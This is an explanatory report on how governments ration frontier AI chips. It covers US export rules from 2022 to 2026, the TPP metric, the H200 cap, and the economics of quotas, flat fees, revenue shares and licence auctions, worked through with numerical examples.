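# Quotas, Fees, Revenue Shares and Auctions for Rationing Frontier AI Compute

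## What is being rationed, and with which instruments?

Compute is processing power. Developers train their most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips linked together in a data centre, and they need more of the same chips to run those models for users. Frontier compute means the most advanced of these chips and the data centres built from them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted its sale, mainly to China. At first it refused almost all sales of chips above a set level of performance. Later it allowed some, under a cap and in return for a share of the revenue. Any government that wants something between free sale and a ban has to choose among such instruments, and governments have faced much the same choice over imports and pollution for decades.

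### Why chips, and why so few firms make them

An AI developer combines data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and so is a finished model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make another for almost nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to regulate than any of these. A large cluster fills a building and draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them from a buyer. Officials can also count chips and add up their speed.

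It also helps that there are few suppliers. AI chips grew out of graphics processors (GPUs), which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones, and AMD sells rival designs. A small number of firms dominate design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, and newcomers cannot easily join them. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) explains that each chip holds billions of transistors, only a few companies can make one, and the special memory that goes with it is also scarce. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that sum to grow by 75% in 2026. While factories run at their limit, a chip withheld from one buyer usually goes to another, so an export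 restriction changes who holds compute more than how much exists.

But counting compute has limits. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American and European rules on large training runs have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Export controls likewise depend on knowing where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, but they provide no way to find out. Some dangerous systems may also need too little compute to be caught by a limit on large clusters. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised models for military use.

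### How US rules measure a chip

A simple count treats a slow chip and a fast one alike. US export rules therefore use a measure of computing power called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

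TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

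The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. It also covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine. A lower tier of chips needed a licence or prior notice.

The choice of measure matters because chip designers respond to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded to the first limits, set in October 2022, with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, in which it had slowed the links between chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. After the 2023 thresholds restricted both chips, Nvidia released the H20, which had fewer processing cores but kept very fast memory and suited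 the running of finished models. TPP does not measure memory. For this or a similar reason, the January 2026 rule that opened a path for the more powerful H200 required both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Quotas present the same problem, because a quota in chips encourages sellers to ship the fastest chips the rule permits, while a quota in TPP encourages chips that are strong in whatever TPP leaves out.

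### Chips sold and hours rented

The stock of compute is all the chips in place, and the flow is the computing they do, which data centres sell by the hour. Export caps limit additions to the stock. Chips keep working for years after they are sold, so the stock can grow even if the annual quota stays the same. If a country imports its full quota of 10,000 chips a year and each chip lasts five years, its stock grows to 50,000 and then levels off.

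Training consumes a flow of computation, which can be measured in chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations a second, one chip performs about 10^18 operations in an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take at least 9 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 such chips for 39 days or 1,000 chips for a little over a year. A developer can rent these chips instead of owning them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best processors could rent them by the hour in someone else's data centre. Using chips in another country over a network, without importing them, is usually called remote access.

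A government can act at three points.

- **Export.** Officials can require a licence before a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. This governs where chips go and who receives them, and it is where the United States has done most.
- **The data centre.** Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and a government can make them check who their customers are. Ansari notes the weakness: a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several others.
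- **Large training runs at home.** EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US order of 2023 required developers to report large runs, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Neither measure limited how much compute a developer could use.

In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to data centres. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips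 will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million TPP in total. About 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP ceiling would reach that figure. The threshold still limits the capacity a customer can draw on, not the hours it uses.

### Four aims in one policy

US officials have given several reasons for these controls, and the reasons do not all call for the same rule.

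One aim is to deny a rival advanced chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China wanted these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and it named weapons of mass destruction and surveillance among its concerns. Keeping a lead is a different aim, because the rival may grow so long as the leader grows as fast. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 rule, rests partly on this idea. Its conditions are meant to ensure that computing capabilities in the destination country do not exceed those of the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, went further and said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

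Raising revenue became an aim in August 2025, when the US government agreed to take 15% of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China. It later added a 25% charge on the H200. The last aim, reducing the danger from powerful models, appears more in research than in export rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss using compute to slow or redirect AI progress and to enforce bans on reckless development, wherever it happens.

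According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), policymakers must balance control of the technology, promotion of American products and leverage over other governments. Seeking leverage gives them another reason to withhold some chips, even from friendly countries, so that they have something to trade.

These aims conflict because they call for different policies. A government that only wants to deny a rival compute would set the rival's allowance near zero and leave everyone else alone. A government that wants revenue needs the sales to continue. If it fears the models themselves, it also has to consider chips in its own country, since a domestic developer can build something dangerous too.

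### The four instruments

In a hypothetical case, foreign buyers would buy 100,000 chips of one model at $30,000 each, but the government wants them to have fewer.

A **quota**, or cap, is a fixed limit on the quantity that firms may sell or use, measured in chips or computing power. Here the government might let sellers ship at most 60,000 chips. Real quotas can take other forms. The H200 rule caps shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed most countries about 50,000 chips' worth of computing power each over three years.

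A **licence fee** is a fixed sum per chip, per unit of compute or per licence. If the fee is $5,000 a chip, for example, buyers or sellers must pay the extra amount, and some sales are no longer worthwhile. The government knows the fee in advance, but not how many chips will be sold.

A **revenue share** is a percentage of the sale price, known in law and customs as an ad valorem charge. A 25% share of a $30,000 chip is $7,500. A flat fee stays the same whatever the price, so it takes a larger proportion of the price of cheaper chips. A $5,000 fee is half the price of a $10,000 chip but an eighth of the price of a $40,000 one.

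In a **licence auction**, the government sells a fixed number of licences to the highest bidders. It might offer 60,000 licences, each covering one chip. The quantity is the same as under the quota, and the bidding sets the charge.

The word "licence" appears in several of these, but a licence is only a permission. It is the same permission whether a government gives it away to the first applicant or to firms with a record of past sales, attaches a price to it, or auctions it. Governments can also combine instruments, as in the H200 arrangement, which has both a cap and a percentage charge.

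### How officials decide on a licence

US export licensing policy tells officials how to treat an application. Under a **presumption of denial**, they refuse it unless there is strong reason not to. Under **case-by-case review**, they weigh it on its facts. Some lawyers describe the presumption as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 chip from the presumption to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

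Neither a presumption of denial nor case-by-case review sets a number or a price. The presumption works much like a quota of zero with rare exceptions. Case-by-case review lets officials decide the quantity, so a firm planning production cannot know in advance how much they will allow, even where the rule also sets an upper limit.

Export licensing depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even where it was not enforcing the licence requirement for the country of delivery.

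### Leakage and smuggling

Leakage means restricted computing power reaching barred users, or activity moving outside the rule's reach, whether lawfully or not. Smuggling is unlawful leakage, in which someone moves controlled chips to barred users. For example, a trader smuggles chips by declaring that a shipment is for a data centre in Southeast Asia and then forwarding it to a barred buyer in China. Nvidia's H800 was an example of lawful leakage, because the company designed the chip to fit the limits then in force.

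Remote access is harder to classify as either smuggling or lawful leakage. Many firms treated it as lawful before November 2026, but the new rule came with assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable". The classification matters because better policing can reduce smuggling, but stopping lawful leakage requires a rule change.

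### US policy from 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department imposes controls on advanced AI chips for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | It adopts thresholds in TPP and performance density, and extends the licence requirement to more countries | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework | Congressional Research Service |
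| By May 2025 | It requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| August 2025 | It approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of proceeds for the government | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment | Congressional Research Service |
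| January 2026 | A 25% tariff and case-by-case review for H200-class chips take effect | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries and rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
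| 3 December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answers questions about chip smuggling before a Senate committee | ABC News |

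## When do a cap and a charge have the same effect, and who collects the money?

A government can reduce sales of a chip by capping the number sold or by imposing a charge that raises its price. If many firms compete to sell the chip and the government knows what buyers will pay, either method can produce the same sales at the same price, and the two differ only in who collects the money. But a few firms dominate the sale of AI chips, and when a seller is dominant, a cap and a charge have different effects, as do a flat fee and a percentage of the price.

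An invented example makes the differences easy to see. Foreign demand for one model of chip is

P = 50 − 0.05Q

where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q is annual sales in thousands of chips. To sell another 100,000 chips, sellers must lower the price by $5,000. Each chip costs $10,000 to make.

### Many competing sellers

Competition pushes the price down to the $10,000 cost, and buyers take 800,000 chips a year. The government wants them to have 300,000. If it caps sales at that number, buyers bid against one another until the price reaches 50 − 0.05 × 300 = 35, or $35,000. If it charges a fee of $25,000 a chip, sellers need $35,000 to cover the fee and the cost, and at that price buyers want 300,000. A revenue share of 71% gives the same result, since 71% of $35,000 is about $25,000.

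The economist Jagdish Bhagwati set out this equivalence in 1965 for import quotas and tariffs, which are charges on imports. A quota raises the price at home above the price abroad, and economists call the gap the implicit tariff. Under competition, replacing the quota with a tariff of that size would leave imports unchanged.

Buyers pay $25,000 above cost on each of 300,000 chips, or $7.5 billion in total. The treasury collects this money under the fee, while under the cap it is quota rent, which is the gap between what buyers will pay for a capped good and what it costs to supply, times the quantity sold. Buyers also lose $6.25 billion in benefits, net of cost, from the 500,000 chips they no longer get. A government that restricts chips has to believe that the harm it prevents outweighs this loss, or give little weight to losses abroad.

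All of this assumes that demand does not change. Kreinin (1970), in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*, showed that tariffs and quotas have different effects when demand changes, even under competition.

### Who gets the quota rent?

The rent goes to whoever can buy at the low price and sell at the high one. If the government divides the cap among the sellers, they raise their price to $35,000 and keep the difference. Feenstra (1995) reports in *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy* that foreign exporters earned the rents from nearly all US import quotas this way. Many of those quotas were "voluntary" export restraints, under which the exporting side limited its own shipments. A US cap on chip exports has the same structure, except that the exporters who gain are American.

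If the licences go to importers, competing sellers still charge $10,000 and an importer can resell the chip for $35,000, so a licence for one chip is worth $25,000. A middleman can also profit without a licence. If a seller keeps to a list price of $20,000 while buyers are willing to pay $35,000, a trader who obtains chips at the list price can resell them and keep $15,000 on each. Charges create opportunities for middlemen too. The Tax Policy Center asked what would stop American producers from avoiding the revenue share by selling to an intermediary who resells to China.

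The treasury gets the rent if it charges the right fee, or if it auctions the licences to enough competing bidders. With an auction, officials don't need to work out the rent beforehand, which is hard because, as Feenstra explains, nobody directly observes how much a quota has raised the price. Researchers usually estimate the fall in quantity and apply an assumed elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price, so the answer depends heavily on that assumption. A better method, where the data exist, is to compare prices with those in a similar market that has no quota.

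### What firms spend to win a licence

So far, this section has treated the rent as a transfer from one party to another. Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that firms may instead use it up in competing for it, so that nobody gains.

How firms compete for licences depends on how officials allot them. If officials allot them in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity they do not need. A chip quota based on data-centre floor space would encourage half-empty data centres for the same reason. If officials allot licences by the number of applications, too many small traders enter the business. If officials use their own judgement, firms spend money on trips to the capital, and some pay bribes or hire retired officials. Bribes use up resources as well as transferring money, because they make government posts more attractive and people then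 spend years qualifying for them.

Krueger's model has a country that grows food, exports some of it and imports consumer goods. Its people can work on farms, distribute imports or seek import licences. A quota fixes imports at M, which raises the margin on each unit and makes distribution pay better than farming. People leave the farms to seek licences until the average earnings of distributors and licence seekers, taken together, fall to the farm wage:

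w = pM / (D + R)

Here w is the farm wage, p is the distributor's margin per unit, D is the number of people who distribute imports, and R is the number who seek licences. Rearranging gives pM = wD + wR. The labour needed for distribution costs wD in any case. The rest of the total margin, wR, is the rent. It equals the wages that the licence seekers could have earned on farms, so the waste equals the rent. A tariff that allowed the same imports would leave those people growing food, so the country would be better off.

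In the chip example, suppose a serious bid for licences costs $10 million in lawyers, lobbyists and idle buildings. With $7.5 billion to win, it is worth bidding until 750 firms have entered, by which point they have spent the whole $7.5 billion. A fee would have restricted sales just as much and left the money with the treasury. If the firms are all in the exporting country, that country earns no more from selling 300,000 chips than from selling none. Krueger similarly concluded that a complete ban on imports can be better than a quota for which firms compete. The waste is greater when demand is inelastic, meaning that buyers cut back little as the price rises, because the rent is larger.

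This is more an upper estimate than a forecast. It assumes that anyone can enter the contest, that firms care only about average winnings, and that their spending has no other use. Krueger found that rents in India and Turkey in the 1960s were large relative to national income but, as the economist David Henderson notes, did not estimate what share of their value people spent pursuing them. Gordon Tullock, an economist who also studied rent-seeking, tentatively thought that such spending was not very large in democracies.

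Few companies could claim an export licence for frontier chips, which also limits the resources wasted in competing for one. The drawback, as Krueger saw, is that a government that restricts entry to save resources openly favours one group. If licences went to Chinese buyers instead, many more claimants would compete for them, and Krueger's full argument about waste would apply.

### One dominant seller

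A monopolist already holds back sales to keep its price up. In the example, the seller must lower the price of every chip slightly to sell one more, so each additional chip adds less revenue than its price. That extra revenue is 50 − 0.1Q. It equals the cost of 10 at 400,000 chips, so the seller stops there and charges $30,000 each, for a profit of $8 billion.

If the government now caps sales at 300,000, the price rises to $35,000 as before. The seller makes $7.5 billion and the treasury gets nothing. Feenstra points out that a cap must reduce a monopolist's profit, because the monopolist had already chosen the most profitable quantity. But here profit falls by only $0.5 billion, so almost all of the apparent quota rent is profit the company was earning before the cap.

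Bhagwati's equivalence fails in this case. Under the cap, the seller receives the full $35,000 that buyers pay, so the implicit tariff is zero. But if the government replaced the cap with a zero tariff, sales would return to 400,000. *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968) makes this point about a foreign monopolist and explains that the tariff that would match the quota is higher than zero. In the example, that tariff is $10,000 a chip.

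The original 1965 argument concerned a monopolist inside the importing country. Under a tariff, that firm cannot charge more than the price of imports plus the tariff, because its customers would import instead. Under a quota, customers cannot import more once the quota is filled, so the firm can raise its price. *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production, Smuggling, and the Non-Equivalence* describes this as perhaps the best-known case in which tariffs and quotas differ. A dominant Chinese chipmaker would be in the same position. Once buyers had used up an American cap, it would face no American competition for the remaining demand, whereas under an American fee it would still have to compete with American chips, though they would be more expensive.

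A cap can even raise profits when there are two sellers. Suppose two firms in the example each choose how many chips to sell, taking the other's sales as given. Together they sell about 533,000 chips at $23,300 each and make $7.1 billion. If the government divides a cap of 300,000 between them, their joint profit rises to $7.5 billion, because neither can undercut the other by selling more. Feenstra cites theoretical work that similarly finds that a quota near the free-trade level leads to more collusive pricing. A company may therefore prefer a cap to open competition, even if it complains about the cap.

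### A flat fee against a share of revenue

A charge gives the treasury part of the monopolist's profit, but how much depends on its form. With a flat fee, the seller treats the fee as an additional cost. A fee of $10,000 doubles the cost to 20, and 50 − 0.1Q equals 20 at 300,000 chips. With a revenue share of s, the seller keeps only the fraction 1 − s of any extra revenue, so it stops where

50 − 0.1Q = 10 / (1 − s)

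A 50% share makes the right-hand side 20, and sales again fall to 300,000.

| Rule for the monopolist | Chips sold | Price | Seller's profit | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | $30,000 | $8.0bn | 0 |
| Cap of 300,000 | 300,000 | $35,000 | $7.5bn | 0 |
| Fee of $10,000 a chip | 300,000 | $35,000 | $4.5bn | $3.0bn |
| 50% revenue share | 300,000 | $35,000 | $2.25bn | $5.25bn |
| 25% revenue share | 367,000 | $31,700 | $5.0bn | $2.9bn |
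| Cap of 300,000 and 25% share | 300,000 | $35,000 | $4.9bn | $2.6bn |

The 50% revenue share raises $5.25 billion and the flat fee raises $3 billion, although buyers see no difference. A seller that raises its price by $1,000 keeps the full $1,000 per chip under the fee but only $500 under the share. Sellers therefore gain less under the share by holding back sales to push up the price, so the government has to take more money to reduce sales to the same level.

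Blackorby and Murty (2007), in *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes*, trace this idea to Knut Wicksell in 1896 and its full demonstration to Suits and Musgrave in 1955. Skeath and Trandel later made the stronger claim that for any flat tax on a monopolist, there is a percentage tax that leaves everyone better off. In the example, replacing the $10,000 fee with a 28% share does so by lowering the price to $31,900, raising the seller's profit to $4.7 billion and raising the treasury's revenue to $3.2 billion.

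But under the 28% share the company sells 361,000 chips, not 300,000. In the tax literature, those additional sales are a benefit, since monopolists sell too little. A government rationing frontier compute wants to limit sales, so for its purpose the extra sales are a defect.

Blackorby and Murty also dispute the claim itself. If a fee and a share produce the same output, switching between them does not change the total of profit and tax revenue, which is $7.5 billion either way in the example. The switch makes some people richer and others poorer, because some own more of the company than others. In a model of the whole economy, neither tax is better for everyone. The same applies to chips. If a cap would have held sales at 300,000 anyway, Chinese buyers pay no more under a 50% share, and the $5.25 billion comes from the shareholders of an American company.

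This also explains how a cap and a revenue share work together, as in the H200 arrangement. With a 25% share alone, the company would sell 367,000 chips, so a cap of 300,000 sets the quantity and the share only divides the profit. The government could raise the share to 50% without reducing sales further. It could also sell the company an annual licence for a lump sum. The company would pay any sum below $8 billion and go on selling 400,000 chips.

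A charge does not end lobbying. Abolishing the $10,000 fee would add $3.5 billion to the monopolist's profit, so the company has good reason to spend money lobbying for a lower rate. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna, 1989) examines a separate problem that arises when auctions involve a monopolist.

### How far does a 25% share reduce sales?

On a product with a high margin, a revenue share works mostly as a tax on profit. The 25% share in the table cuts sales by only a twelfth, from 400,000 to about 367,000, because the seller behaves as if its cost had risen by a third, from $10,000 to $13,333, and that increase is small relative to the $30,000 price. If the chip cost only $2,000 to make, the monopolist would sell 480,000 without a charge and about 473,000 with one. The price would rise by about $330, and the treasury would collect $3.1 billion. Reducing sales to 300,000 at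 that cost would require a 90% share.

Nvidia reported such a margin, 74.8%, for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so production costs took about a quarter of revenue. In the example, the seller's margin before any charge is 67% when a chip costs $10,000 to make and 92% when it costs $2,000. A cost of about $7,200 gives Nvidia's margin. The US government set a 25% revenue share for the H200, which Lawfare regards as an illegal export tax. In the example, a 25% share would reduce sales by about 6% at the $7,200 cost.

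That is a rough check, because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells. The company also expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, on a forecast that assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Accounting cost may also be the wrong measure. When factories are full, the true cost of selling a chip to China is what another customer would have paid for it, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the supply of Nvidia's chips still could not meet demand.

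During a shortage, even a moderate revenue share can move a lot of compute from one country to another. Suppose an American buyer would pay $25,000 for any chip that does not go to China. The seller then treats $25,000 as its cost and sells China 250,000 chips at $37,500 each. A 25% revenue share on the Chinese sales alone would cut them by a third, to about 167,000, and the other 83,000 chips would go to American buyers. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* concludes instead that competition between customers during the shortage might let Nvidia raise its prices enough to offset the 25% entirely. In the example, the price in China rises by only 11%, while a full offset would require a 33% increase.

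How much of the charge the seller passes on also depends on the shape of demand. If demand is a straight line, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, which discourages the seller from passing on the charge. If buyers instead cut their purchases by the same percentage for every 1% price rise, a monopolist would raise its price enough to recover the share in full. At a 75% margin, a 25% share would then raise the price by a third and reduce sales by about a third.

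Reports about Nvidia's pricing give mixed evidence on whether it could pass the charge on to Chinese customers. According to a Bank of America note cited in Axios' *What investors see in the sale of AI chips to China* (2025), strong Chinese demand gave Nvidia and AMD pricing power. A week later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Raise H20 Prices to Shield Profits* (2025) relayed a claim that Nvidia was preparing to raise the price of the H20 by up to 18%. A seller needs a 17.6% rise to recover a 15% share, so an 18% rise would have put the whole charge on Chinese customers. In the straight-line example, the price rises by about 3%. For the H200, however, Zuhair's *NVIDIA Plans to Make the H200 AI Chip an Appealing Option* relayed a report that Nvidia would ask only slightly more than for the much slower H20, at a time when the industry doubted that Beijing would want the chip. None of these reports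 shows what customers paid.

Rival Chinese chips would make demand more elastic, because buyers could buy elsewhere. Suppose their arrival changes demand to P = 30 − 0.025Q. Without a charge, the monopolist still sells 400,000 chips, but at $20,000, and its margin falls to 50%. A 25% share now cuts its sales by a sixth, to 333,000, which is twice the earlier reduction. In the extreme case, a Chinese firm offers an equally good chip for $13,000. The American seller would have to match that price and would keep $9,750 per chip after the charge. That is less than the chip costs to make, so the seller would leave the market.

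A revenue share therefore reduces American sales most when it restricts Chinese compute least, since many of the lost customers buy Chinese chips instead. The charge may also speed up this switch. The Tax Policy Center expected it to give China a further incentive to make its own AI chips.

### Why a cap on units favours better units

Feenstra's account of import quotas explains why a cap on the number of chips favours faster chips. A firm that can use its allowance for any model will shift towards whichever earns the most above cost, until all models earn the same amount above cost. Adding this amount to every price raises the cheapest model's price by the largest percentage, so buyers move to more expensive models. Economists call this quality upgrading.

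Suppose competing sellers offer a basic chip that costs $10,000 and has a TPP of 8,000, and a better one that costs $20,000 and has a TPP of 16,000. If a cap on units adds $25,000 to the price of each, they sell for $35,000 and $45,000. The better chip then costs 29% more than the basic one instead of twice as much, but still has twice the computing power. If all buyers switched to the better chip, the same cap of 300,000 chips would allow 4.8 billion TPP instead of 2.4 billion.

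A cap counted in TPP removes this incentive. The better chip uses twice as much of the allowance, so its premium is twice as large. The prices become $35,000 and $70,000, the same ratio as without the cap. When sellers compete, a flat fee per chip encourages upgrading as a unit cap does, while a fee per unit of TPP or a revenue share doesn't change the ratio. A TPP cap still encourages upgrades to memory, because TPP doesn't count it. If faster memory adds $4,000 to the cost of the basic chip, it makes that chip 40% more expensive without a cap, but only 11% more expensive when both versions carry a $25,000 premium.

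The prediction has held up in several industries. After Japan and the European Community agreed to restrain steel exports to the United States in 1969, the average price of imported steel rose by 15% in a year. Feenstra attributes nearly half of that rise to a shift to more expensive kinds of steel. In *Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74*, Boorstein and Feenstra estimate that this distortion cost about 1% of spending on the imports, less than the quota rents. Harrigan found the reverse effect after textile quotas ended in January 2005, when the quality of previously restricted Chinese goods fell substantially.

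A monopolist that makes a single model may respond differently. Krishna (1985), in *Tariffs vs. Quotas with Endogenous Quality*, showed that if the buyers a quota drives out care less about quality than the average buyer, the seller improves the product to suit those who remain, and that quality falls if they care more. For chips, the first buyers to drop out are probably firms with modest uses, while developers who train large models stay and pay for speed. In that case, a monopolist under a unit cap would also have reason to make its chip faster, up to whatever limit the export rules set.

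## What happened when the United States capped AI chip sales?

The United States has written two numerical caps on AI chip exports since the start of 2025. It dropped the first, the AI Diffusion Rule, before its caps took effect. The second covers Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and has applied to sales to China since January 2026. Few of those chips have reached the mainland, mainly because the Chinese government has set a tighter limit.

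### The Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its final days, divided countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, still could not buy them. The caps applied to the large middle group that remained. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the aim was to keep the largest computing clusters and most powerful models in the United States and allied countries, without disturbing most commercial trade.

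Each country in the middle group could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s from 2025 to 2027. The H100 preceded the H200 and has the same processing speed but less memory. The rule measured allocations in TPP, so a country could buy more slow chips or fewer fast ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation was roughly 790 million TPP. A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the US government.

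Each company could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, an exemption meant for research and modest commercial use.

Large cloud providers could exceed the country caps if they met strict security standards and reported regularly on their chips. Each of these vetted firms could install up to 7% of its own computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25% across the whole group. American firms also had to keep most of their chips in the United States. A provider with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put 70,000 in a single country, which is more than that country's entire allocation. Even these firms could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world, though the size limit was to rise every year.

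Carnegie warned that a buyer could exploit the small-order exemption by setting up several shell companies to import many chips without applying for a licence. Thirty such companies could have imported 51,000 H100-equivalents in one year, about as many as a country's three-year allocation. Carnegie proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 chips, then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved.

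Other objections concerned fairness between countries. India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Every capped country had the same limit of 50,000 chips, whatever its size. That would have covered a good deal of commercial use in most countries, but India would probably have run out quickly. Carnegie saw little point in the 7% limit because the security standards and the 25% limit already dealt with the main risks.

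In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule. So nobody knows how well the country caps would have worked. Carnegie also had doubts about the alternatives. It 
argued that smugglers would move to other countries if officials restricted only those where smuggling had appeared, and that officials would need far more staff to negotiate with each government separately. The Biden administration had spent months helping to broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

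### The H200 rule

The January 2026 rule caps shipments of each product separately. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it falls below the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must also show that total shipments of that product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. An application without the required certification reverts to a presumption of denial.

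The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit in TPP. For a single product, this is the same as counting chips, because every unit has the same score. American shipments count from the day the product went on sale until the application date. The cap is therefore a running total, whereas most import quotas set an annual amount.

Tying the cap to American sales also stops Nvidia from designing another chip specially for China, like the H20, because a new chip that no American customer has bought would have a cap of zero.

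The other conditions cover supply, customers and testing.

- **Supply.** Exports must not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for advanced chips. Nor may they take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Customers.** The chips must not go to military users or to weapons programmes. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer will screen its own customers. It must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
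- **Testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. It may test a sample, and it cannot have a financial stake in the sale.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judges these safeguards almost impossible to enforce. Its strongest argument is about supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H200, uses the same production process for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of the fast memory these chips need, had sold its entire 2026 output. If every part of the supply chain is full, it is hard to see how an exporter could honestly certify that sales to China take nothing from American customers. The condition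 also does not protect customers in allied countries, who could lose chips to China without the exporter breaking the rule.

CNAS doubts that a company such as Alibaba would report its own users to a foreign government when Chinese law requires it to help China's security services. The laboratory test is easier to enforce because it takes place in the United States, but it checks only what the chip is, not who will use it.

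### How many chips does a 50% cap allow?

CNAS estimated the ceiling from sales figures compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, and CNAS took 2 million of these to be H200s. It assumed that 85% went to American customers, because the United States holds roughly that share of the AI computing power outside China. The ceiling is half of the American total:

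2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000 chips

Epoch AI estimated that total sales of AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, were equal in computing power to only 97,000 H200s. The same steps give a ceiling of about 41,000 H200-equivalents, which is about 31,000 actual chips because the MI325X is faster than the H200.

The two ceilings total nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce less than half that much computing power in 2026. If officials also licensed older qualifying products such as the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million. These figures are rough, partly because the 85% describes where AI chips of every kind are installed, and H200 buyers may have been spread differently.

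The cap has almost stopped growing, because American customers moved to newer chips in early 2025 and now buy few H200s. Once China has bought its 850,000 chips, sales would have to end, no matter how much computing power the United States adds. The cap also becomes stricter relative to American compute, which CNAS notes has historically tripled each year. At that rate, an allowance worth a tenth of American compute today would be worth a thirtieth in a year.

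The cap can also loosen suddenly. If the government made Blackwell chips eligible on the same terms, the allowance would jump by half the number of Blackwell chips that American customers had ever bought. Which products qualify therefore matters more than the 50% figure.

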